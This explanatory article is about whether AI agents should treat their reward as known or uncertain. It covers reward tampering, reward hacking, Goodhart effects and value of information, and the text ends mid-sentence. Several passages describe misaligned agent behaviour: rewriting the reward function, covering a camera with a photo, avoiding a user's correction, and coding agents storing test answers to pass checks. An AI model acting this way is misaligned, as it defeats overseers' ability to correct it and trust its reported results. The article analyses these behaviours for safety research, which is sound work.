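# Known Reward or Uncertain Reward: What a Capable Agent Should Take Its Objective to Be

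## What does it mean for an agent to know its reward?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, from a thermostat to a household robot. Engineers usually specify an agent's goal with a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how well it serves that goal. The agent then tries to collect as much reward as it can. Most of the theory takes the reward function as given. Since the mid-2010s, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a number of colleagues have argued instead that whatever objective people write down is only evidence about what they want, so a capable agent should stay unsure of its true reward. Both sides use the same mathematics, and much of their disagreement is about what "knowing the reward" means within it.

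### A robot and a desk

Suppose a robot's owner has left papers all over a desk. A state is a description of everything that matters for the task, and this task has two states, papers on the desk and papers in the drawer. Each minute the robot either files or waits. Filing moves the papers to the drawer four times out of five and otherwise leaves them on the desk. Waiting changes nothing. The reward function gives 1 for every minute that begins with the papers in the drawer and 0 for every other minute. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "file if the papers are on the desk, wait if they are in the drawer".

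To compare policies, one adds up the reward that each can be expected to bring. An endless future could make that sum infinite, so the theory multiplies a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, papers already in the drawer are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Let V be the value of starting with the papers on the desk and following the filing policy. The robot earns nothing in the first minute. After that it has an 80% chance of being in the state worth 10 and a 20% chance of being back where it began:

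V = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V)

This gives V ≈ 8.8. Waiting for ever is worth 0, so the robot should file.

The robot's problem is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in sequence. In symbols it is a list ⟨S, P₀, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, P₀ the probabilities of starting in each, and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. The value of a policy π from state s is its expected total reward:

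V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and π choosing the actions

The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation, of which the calculation for the desk was one line:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], summing over next states s′

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) splits this list into the environment (the states, actions and transition probabilities) and the goal (the reward and discount factor). It separates them because an agent with unlimited data can learn the environment, but cannot learn the goal without some added assumption about how people's goals relate to their behaviour. The robot can learn by trial how often filing fails, but it cannot learn from any number of trials with paper and drawers whether the drawer is the better place.

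### Where the reward sits

The definition contains R but doesn't specify whether the agent has access to R. People often confuse the possibilities. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents diagrams of them side by side.

Programmers can write the reward function into the agent's planner. A robot built this way can calculate the reward for an imagined arrangement of a desk without touching a real one, much as a chess program can recognise checkmate in a position it has never reached. Such an agent learns nothing new about its reward function from past rewards.

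The agent may instead receive a reward signal without seeing the rule behind it. Suppose an app on the owner's phone sends the robot a number every minute. Everitt and colleagues represent this with a hidden parameter in the reward function and a probability distribution over that parameter's possible values. Past rewards matter a great deal here because they give the agent information about the parameter. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, usually takes this form.

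The true reward is the objective people want pursued, whether or not anyone has written it down. If the robot's task is to serve the true reward, the app's numbers, the owner's instructions and any reward function in the robot's own code are only evidence about it. Assistance games have this structure. In these games, a person and a machine share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The machine never sees the rewards and may finish the game unsure how much reward it received.

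A small puzzle world in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows how much an agent's behaviour can differ between these arrangements. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on squares that change the function's settings directly.

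An agent that maximises the signal it receives will flip the settings until both objects give reward, then deliver both. An agent that plans by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would make it later act against that function, avoids the user and collects rocks. A variant that plans as if no correction could affect its later choices does not try to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds. An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds. These are calculations of optimal behaviour, and the last depends on the agent knowing that the correction is trustworthy. The agent can't learn this from reward, since it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to build in a belief about how the user's corrections relate to the user's wishes.

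### Uncertain about what?

An agent can be uncertain about how the world works, how it will be scored, or what people want. It might be uncertain about all three at once.

| Uncertainty about | For the robot | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How the world works | How often filing fails | Trying it |
| How the agent will be scored | Whether the app pays for papers in the drawer or for a bare desk | Watching the scores come in |
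| What people want | Whether the owner would rather keep the papers in their present piles | Evidence from the owner, plus an assumption about how it relates to the owner's wishes |

The dispute over known and uncertain rewards is about what people want, but it is often argued with examples about scoring. Reinforcement learners begin in complete ignorance of their reward and cope well, but that ignorance fades with experience, so it does not show that uncertainty about what people want is nothing new. After enough minutes with the app, the robot can predict every score, but it has only learned a proxy reward, the reward function that someone wrote or that a system learned, which may differ from the true one. Similarly, a system that hedges because it cannot tell what a test is checking is unsure of its score, and this is no sign that it is trying to serve the tester's purpose. A reward-seeker,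 meaning a trained model that aims at the grader's verdict itself, could be uncertain in the same way.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2022) describes how, in the 1980s, AI researchers gave up the idea that a machine could know for certain the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and began using probability instead. Russell finds it odd that they mostly did not do the same for objectives, even in problems such as recommending medical treatment, where the wishes of patients, relatives, doctors and insurers all count and a system cannot know them in advance.

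### Two candidate rewards

Bayes' rule is the tool for handling such uncertainty. Suppose the robot considers two candidates for the true reward. Under Tidy, the owner wants the papers in the drawer. Under Leave, the owner wants them left alone because the piles are arranged for the owner's work. The robot's prior, its probabilities before it considers the new evidence, is 0.7 for Tidy and 0.3 for Leave.

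The robot files the papers. The owner comes in, takes them out again and spreads them over the desk. An owner who likes a tidy desk might do that occasionally, to look for a document; call it a 10% chance. An owner who wanted the piles left alone would probably do it; call it 80%. Bayes' rule is:

P(reward | evidence) = P(evidence | reward) × P(reward) / P(evidence)

The numerator is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for Tidy and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for Leave. P(evidence) is their sum, 0.31. Dividing each numerator by 0.31 gives posterior probabilities (the probabilities after the evidence) of about 0.23 for Tidy and 0.77 for Leave.

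Papers in the drawer are worth +1 under Tidy and −1 under Leave, and papers on the desk are worth 0 under both. Before the owner came in, filing had an expected worth of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Afterwards it is 0.23 − 0.77 = −0.54, so the robot should switch from filing the papers to leaving them on the desk, even though it has received no reward.

The robot's update depended largely on the 10% and the 80%, and the robot had to get those numbers from somewhere. If the owner had been equally likely to pull the papers out under either candidate, the robot's probabilities for the two candidates would not have changed. The same rule also works with evidence other than actions. Inverse reward design, for example, applies it to the reward function that a designer wrote.

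### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition of an agent. Dewey's value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which gives a number to a whole history of actions and observations. Given the history so far, h₀, it picks the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | h₀, a) × [ Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h) ]

The outer sum runs over complete histories h, weighting each by its probability if the agent takes action a now. The inner sum averages the scores of h under every candidate U, weighting each score by the probability of that U given h. An agent with a known objective is the special case in which one candidate always has probability 1.

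P(U | h) refers to the complete history, not to what the agent believes today, and this difference can change what the agent does. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives an example borrowed from an Eddie Izzard sketch, in which an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be what it should value, and it may ask which before acting. If it judges every future by its present even odds, asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent does not ask. If it judges each future by the values it would hold there, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. Armstrong faults Dewey's formulation for mixing the two methods, because it fails to separate worlds that the agent cannot tell apart by observation.

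Even the better method can fail if the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake" but keeps its odds even until somebody says so. Asking is now worth 1 and silence is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question and causes the three deaths. An ordinary belief about a fact could not behave this way, since someone who knows what they are about to be told should already believe it. Armstrong therefore requires that no action change the expected probability of any candidate reward, including when that probability is conditional on any other fact.

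Armstrong, Leike and colleagues later generalized these ideas in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse holds when the set of possible environments is large enough. So an agent with a probability distribution over rewards will try to learn what people want, rather than steer the answer, only if that distribution is about something its actions cannot change.

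### The standard model and Russell's alternative

Russell calls the known-reward picture the standard model. People define the objective, the machine works out how to achieve it, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to succeed. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and not ends, to the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Other fields take a similar approach. Control theorists minimise costs, and economists maximise welfare.

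The standard model has a lot in its favour. Russell credits work within it with satellite-navigation routes, the Deep Blue chess program and AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017. Hadfield-Menell, though a critic, explains that writing out a robot's behaviour in a cluttered room is hopelessly difficult, and that most programs one could write would do nothing coherent. Stating a goal and leaving the actions to an optimiser spares the designer most of that work. The standard model can also handle some uncertainty about the objective. Russell concedes that if no further evidence can ever arrive, an agent unsure between several objectives may as well pursue their average, which is a single definite objective.

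Russell thinks there is very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly outside the laboratory. He repeated this view in October 2026, in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, Russell said that a robot which can only move around a lab may safely take orders such as going to the lift or fetching a visitor, because people can foresee most of what might follow. They have no such assurance with a system that has many more options and acts in the wider world. He also said that building machines that know exactly what we want is unattainable.

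In place of the standard model Russell offers three principles, which he sets out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's sole aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

A machine built this way is sure that it should serve human preferences and unsure only of what they are, so it too has a fixed objective, which is to satisfy those preferences, whatever they are. Russell grants that the standard model would be a special case if people could state their objectives completely and correctly. On his account, the practical difference between the two models is whether the machine keeps receiving information about people's preferences from them while it runs.

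### What agents will do and what people should build

The three principles are a proposal about design, so their merit doesn't depend on whether existing systems pursue a fixed score or are uncertain about their objective. What capable agents will actually do is a separate, descriptive question.

Saying that a trained system "has" a reward takes some care. When all the learning happens before deployment, Everitt and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because the deployed system runs a fixed policy and receives no reward. They still find it useful to say that the system acts as if it were optimising its training reward, because this helps predict what it will do. That claim is therefore a prediction, and it could be false for any given system.

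In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that language models do not optimise a fixed objective. He argued that because developers train them to imitate people, who have goals, the models probably pick up those goals and pursue them on their own account. His evidence was slight, mainly reports of chatbots trying to talk users into marrying them. Imitation is also only part of the training, since developers then tune the models by reinforcement learning against a score. But if he is right about imitation, such a model fits neither the known-reward nor the uncertain-reward picture, because it has goals that nobody wrote down for it and no built-in doubt about whether they are the right ones.

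## What happens when a capable agent optimises exactly what it was told?

### Where a fixed reward works

The rules of chess define a win, so a reward of 1 for winning, 0 for drawing and −1 for losing leaves out nothing that matters to the result. A program that gets better at collecting this reward gets better at chess. Formal proof is similar. A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a system that searches for proofs can take acceptance as its whole objective. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do this once, before the search begins. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) grants that better optimisation serves people better when the objective covers everything they want.

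A known reward also makes an agent easier to predict. Anyone with the reward function and a model of the environment can work out the best policy before building the agent, as in the calculation for the filing robot. They can also test the function on imagined situations and correct it if the scores look wrong. An agent that is still learning its objective is harder to predict, because its behaviour will depend on evidence it has not yet seen.

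### Why the agent need not rewrite its reward

Suppose the filing robot can rewrite its reward function in one minute so that it gives a reward of 1 every minute, wherever the papers are. If the robot maximises whatever reward it will receive, rewriting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while filing is worth only 8.8. The robot therefore rewrites the function, and after that it has no reason to file the papers.

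Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs able to change any part of their own code. They call it current-reward-function optimisation: the agent judges every imagined future by the reward function it has now. Let Θₜ stand for the function's settings at time t, and let k be the present. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the expected value of Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ), summed over future times. The modified agent maximises Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ). The argument then runs as follows:

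1. The settings Θₖ are already in place when the agent chooses its action, so no action can change them.
2. Rewriting the function changes only later settings, which do not appear in the sum. It therefore brings no reward directly.
3. Rewriting could still matter indirectly, because the agent will later act on the new function and so bring about different states.

An agent that takes this indirect effect into account has a reason to keep its present function. The robot would have no reason to file the papers after a rewrite, and its present function assigns a value of 0 to a future in which they stay on the desk. An agent can also plan as if its present function will guide all its later choices. This agent expects a rewrite only to waste a minute, which would reduce the value of filing from 8.8 to 7.9. Both agents leave the function alone and file the papers.

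Of the two agents, only the one that foresees the effect of a correction tries to avoid being corrected, as in the puzzle world of rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

The argument holds only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not its own future settings. If the agent can foresee the effects of changing the function, the function must also carry no information about the world. Otherwise, the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

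The method also leaves the function's inputs open to tampering. A robot that scores the desk through a camera could tape a photograph of a bare desk over the lens, and its intact reward function would return a high score. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy from Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than its raw observations. A robot that remembers taping up the photograph still believes that the papers are on the desk. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. No safeguard against tampering helps if the reward function was wrong to begin with, since the agent will then pursue the wrong objective even without tampering.

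### When the reward leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an incomplete reward function. The state of the world has L attributes that people value, and their utility rises with each. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. The robot receives a proxy that includes fewer than L of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step to maximise that proxy.

For example, a household robot has 16 hours a day to divide between tidying and gardening. The owner's utility is log₂(tidying hours) + log₂(gardening hours), so doubling the time spent on either job adds one point. The robot starts with 2 hours of tidying and 14 of gardening. The owner mentions only the tidying, so the robot moves time from gardening to tidying.

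| Tidying hours | Gardening hours | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 15.9 | 0.1 | 3.99 | 0.7 |
| 15.999 | 0.001 | 4.0 | −6.0 |

The proxy increases with each row of the table. True utility also increases at first, then falls without limit as the garden's share approaches zero.

The theorem generalises this pattern to any continuous proxy that increases in the attributes it mentions and ignores at least one. Fully optimising such a proxy will push true utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

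The theorem depends on both conditions. If every hour were worth the same in either job, moving hours around would leave the total unchanged, and the theorem would not apply. If a timer made the robot garden for at least four hours, utility would end at 5.6, and the owner would still be better off than at the start. With a minimum of one hour, utility would end at 3.9, which is worse than if the robot had done nothing. The theorem therefore applies when an objective omits something people can lose a great deal of and gains in one thing eventually come at the expense of another.

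Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They simulated proxies built from every pair of these attributes, and optimising each proxy eventually left the designers worse off than when they began.

### When the reward is slightly wrong

A proxy might mention everything and merely get the weights wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when any such error could matter. Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its value under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

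J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy scores better on one and worse on the other. If no such change exists, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

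That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. Their proxy values are 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite Markov decision process. Their proof uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the corresponding rewards. We can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a direction in the same space. A policy's value is how far its point lies in that direction.

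Policies that may randomise fill a solid region of this space. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step increases one reward and decreases the other. Starting from a policy inside the region, that step leads to another policy, and the two policies make the rewards hackable. The only exceptions are trivial cases where both functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

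Considering only good policies does not help, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best still fill a solid region. But Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite list of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this proof, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line.

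The same work proves that an agent with the right reward function faces a similar problem if its model of the environment is wrong. Over a solid region of policies, a wrong model either ranks every pair correctly, rates them all equally, or reverses some pair. The reversals can be larger when the agent plans further ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest error of δ in the predicted probabilities, they are at most about 100δ for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000δ for 0.99. An agent that knows the reward exactly can therefore still get a bad outcome if it plans far ahead with an imperfect model.

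Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. They also say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only misranked policies are ones that no training process would find. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the true reward, and should set a threshold for how bad the result must be. Knowing that a proxy is hackable tells us that it can mislead, but not how likely this is or how much harm would follow.

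Small errors in the reward can do great harm in some environments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can stay in a state useful only as a step towards a final goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy reward mistakenly gives M/20 for each moment in the useful state, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there and never pursuing the goal. The designer has treated a means as an end, which is easy to do when rewarding signs of progress.

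### Does greater capability widen the gap?

In the household example, a weak optimiser might stop at eight hours of tidying, which gives the best possible result, while a stronger one would carry on. Early experiments found this pattern fairly often. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and a video game. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks and, in some cases, the training time or the precision of the agents' actions and observations.

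Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and in four of these the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour as the networks grew. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the many cars already on the motorway moving quickly. Greater capability helped in the video game, where the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. More skilful agents survived longer and so collected more points.

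Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem about the extreme case, in which an agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. They compare this agent with two baselines. The first is an untrained system acting without any knowledge, which does little good or harm. The second is a highly capable system pursuing an arbitrary goal, which can do far worse because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between these two baselines.

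The theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v, b)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The safety threshold is v, and b is a number slightly above the average value achieved by pursuing an arbitrary goal. D measures how far apart v and b are:

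D(v, b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

If v is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a modern computer can store easily, though it would be a lot to write by hand. Marklund and colleagues estimate far more for a coding agent, supposing that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the claim that safe specification is out of reach rests on estimates.

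The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of any other. A second version groups similar outcomes but still treats each group as independent of the rest. In both versions, a general fact, such as that people want to stay alive, can't settle the value of billions of outcomes at once. A reward learned from human judgements can draw on many such facts. The theorem does show that as an agent gains access to more of the possible outcomes, a fixed proxy has to be right about more of them.

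*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that stronger optimisation need not be harmful. It studies selection for ever higher scores on a proxy that combines the true goal with an error. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, high scores mostly reflect real success and further optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Two proxies that look equally accurate on ordinary cases can therefore lead to very different results when strongly optimised.

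Evidence from recent language models is mixed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the risks of reward hacking scale directly with capability. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a less simple relationship. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the written specification required. They measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

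Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps. The gaps were larger on longer tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Some failures were deliberate exploits, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the tests. In others, features worked separately but failed together, which could be ordinary incompetence. The smaller gaps of stronger models may therefore reflect better programming as much as less exploitation.

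The results may differ from those of the 2022 experiments because Zhao and colleagues' agents had a written account of the whole task as well as the proxy, and a more capable model can make better use of that account. Pan and colleagues' agents learned only from the proxy, so extra capacity could only help them optimise the proxy. But capability also helps a model find exploits. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only above a certain model size, and only in models that, when probed, also showed an ability to reason about the evaluator. Safety training partly suppressed the hacking without removing this ability.

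Capable models may not optimise anything consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates models' errors into bias (the same mistake each time) and variance (different mistakes on different attempts). In tests on models from 2025, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues expect accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, variance's share of all errors does not show how much damage the consistent errors could do. They also found that combining several attempts reduces the variance, which suggests that developers could build a more consistent optimiser out of an erratic model.

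### Would restraint or better specification be enough?

One reply is to stop optimising in time. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that, under a mild condition, optimising even a proxy with very little information about the true reward can do better than an uninformed policy, if the agent is kept close enough to that policy. Developers already do something similar when they hold a language model near its starting point during training, or stop training early. The proof shows that a suitable amount of restraint exists, but not how much. In the household example, nothing in the proxy indicates that eight hours is the place to stop. Restraint also sacrifices some of what a capable agent could achieve, as do rules for limited optimisation such as quantilisation, which has the agent choose at random among its better options.

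Another reply is that designers can improve the objective. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no fall in true reward, and Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They recommended using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before release. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually correct a fault once they have found it, but they worry that a capable agent has too many possible strategies for anyone to find all the faults in advance.

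Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete objective can suffice in two other cases. If the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody can list the attributes. Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes for which a little more resource would do the most good. In the household example, the owner would ask for more tidying until the robot was spending eight hours on each job, and then stop the robot.

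Regular updates to the reward function guarantee improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. The robot must also allow the updates, which an agent that protects its current reward function would not do.

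## Does uncertainty about the reward change what an agent does?

Whether uncertainty about its reward makes an agent more cautious, or more likely to consult people, depends on whether the agent can still learn about the reward and on how it chooses actions given that uncertainty. If it can learn nothing more and simply maximises expected reward, it behaves exactly as some agent with a single known reward would.

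### Acting on the average

Suppose the household robot finds a box of old magazines in the hall and can either recycle it or leave it. The robot thinks two candidate rewards, Clear and Keep, are equally likely. Under Clear, the owner wants the box gone, and recycling it is worth 10. Under Keep, the owner is fond of the magazines, and recycling them is worth −8. Leaving the box is worth 0 under both. The expected value of recycling is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, so the robot recycles the box. A robot certain that recycling was worth 1 and leaving was worth 0 would do the same.

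The general proof uses the visit counts from the discussion of reward hacking. Write n^π(s, a) for policy π's count for action a in state s, so that its value under a reward function R is Σ n^π(s, a) R(s, a). Now let the agent be unsure of R, and let R̄ be the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

E[V^π(R)] = E[ Σ n^π(s, a) R(s, a) ] = Σ n^π(s, a) E[R(s, a)] = V^π(R̄)

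The middle step holds because the visit counts depend on the policy and the environment, not on which candidate is true. Every policy therefore has the same expected value under the uncertain reward as under R̄, so the same policy is best under both.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent that learns a distribution over rewards by watching an expert can maximise expected reward using only the mean of that distribution. They found this useful because they could average the candidate rewards and solve one ordinary decision problem, instead of searching for a policy that did well across all of them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues make the same point as a warning in an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their method gives a robot a distribution over rewards, but a robot that maximised expected reward would ignore everything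 about the distribution except its mean.

An agent that acts on the average reward can still be careful. If the robot were 90% sure of Clear, but recycling were worth −200 under Keep, the average would be 9 − 20 = −11, and the robot would leave the box. An agent that considered only the most probable candidate would recycle it. But a robot whose reward function simply assigned −11 to recycling would also leave the box, without any uncertainty about the reward.

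The average also depends on how the candidates' scales compare. Doubling every number under Keep doesn't change the owner's preferences under Keep, since leaving the box is still better than recycling it. But recycling is now worth −16 under Keep, so its average falls from 1 to −3 and the robot no longer recycles the box. The agent's designer has to decide how much a point under one candidate is worth relative to a point under another, because the candidates don't determine this.

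### Paying to ask

Now suppose the owner is in the next room, and the robot can ask about the box, but interrupting the owner reduces its reward by c. If the answer is Clear, it recycles the box and gets 10. If the answer is Keep, it leaves the box and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − c = 5 − c. Acting straight away is worth 1, so the robot asks whenever c is below 4. The robot that is certain recycling is worth 1 would not ask for any c above 0, because it has nothing to learn from the answer.

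The proof of the average-reward result fails here at its middle step. A robot that asks will recycle the box if Clear is true and leave it if Keep is true, so its visit counts depend on which candidate is true. The average reward therefore no longer determines the value of its policy.

The 4 is also the robot's expected loss from acting without knowing the reward, because half the time it recycles magazines that it should have left and loses 8. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if the smallest achievable loss of this kind is zero in every environment under consideration, the best policy for the mean reward is also best for each candidate reward that remains possible. Learning the true reward would then not change what the agent does, even if the agent is still unsure which candidate is correct.

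An unreliable answer is worth less. Suppose the owner is distracted and gives the right answer with probability r, whichever candidate is true. If the robot follows the answer, its expected reward is 0.5 × 10r − 0.5 × 8(1 − r), or 9r − 4. It can expect 1 without asking, so it should give up at most 9r − 5 in reward to ask.

| Chance that the answer is right | Most the robot should pay |
|---|---|
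| 100% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 55% | nothing |

At 55%, the answer is still evidence, but too weak to change the robot's choice. Even after hearing "keep", the robot would do slightly better on average by recycling the box.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and so had Janina Hosiasson in a paper of 1931. Suppose an observation has possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, and let U(a | e) be the expected utility of action a once the agent has seen result e. Good's theorem is:

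max over a of Σ P(e) U(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) max over a of U(a | e)

On the left, the agent picks one action and keeps to it whatever the result, while on the right it picks the best action for each result. The right side can't be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same action every time. The right side is larger if some result would make a different action strictly better. For the box, the left side is 1 and the right side is 5.

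The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, and will go on doing both after the observation. It also assumes that the observation costs no money, takes no time, annoys no one, and does not affect the facts on which the success of the actions depends. If the robot's question leads the owner to open the box and grow fond of the magazines again, the question has changed the true reward as well as revealing it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion, that informed decisions are always at least as good, "clearly false". The theorem also does not cover Armstrong's agent, which caused three deaths to avoid hearing the word "cake", because that agent could foresee the direction in which its probabilities would shift. The off-switch game, in which the robot's question means letting a person decide, can break the assumptions in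 other ways.

An agent that could ask many questions also has to choose which to ask. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an apprentice that repeatedly picks the starting state for an expert's next demonstration. It can pick the state that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward, or the one that should most improve its performance. These can be different states because, as with the worthless 55% answer, an agent can learn a lot about the reward without learning anything that would change what it does.

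### When the answer will come later

Often an agent can't ask what someone wants but will eventually be told. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that learns nothing about its reward until a random time, when a person reveals the whole reward function. Their examples are an Uber driver waiting for a customer and a restaurant waiting for an order. Neither knows what the goal will be, but some places to wait and some preparations are better than others.

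They prove that the expected value of the agent's behaviour up to time t is the sum of two terms:

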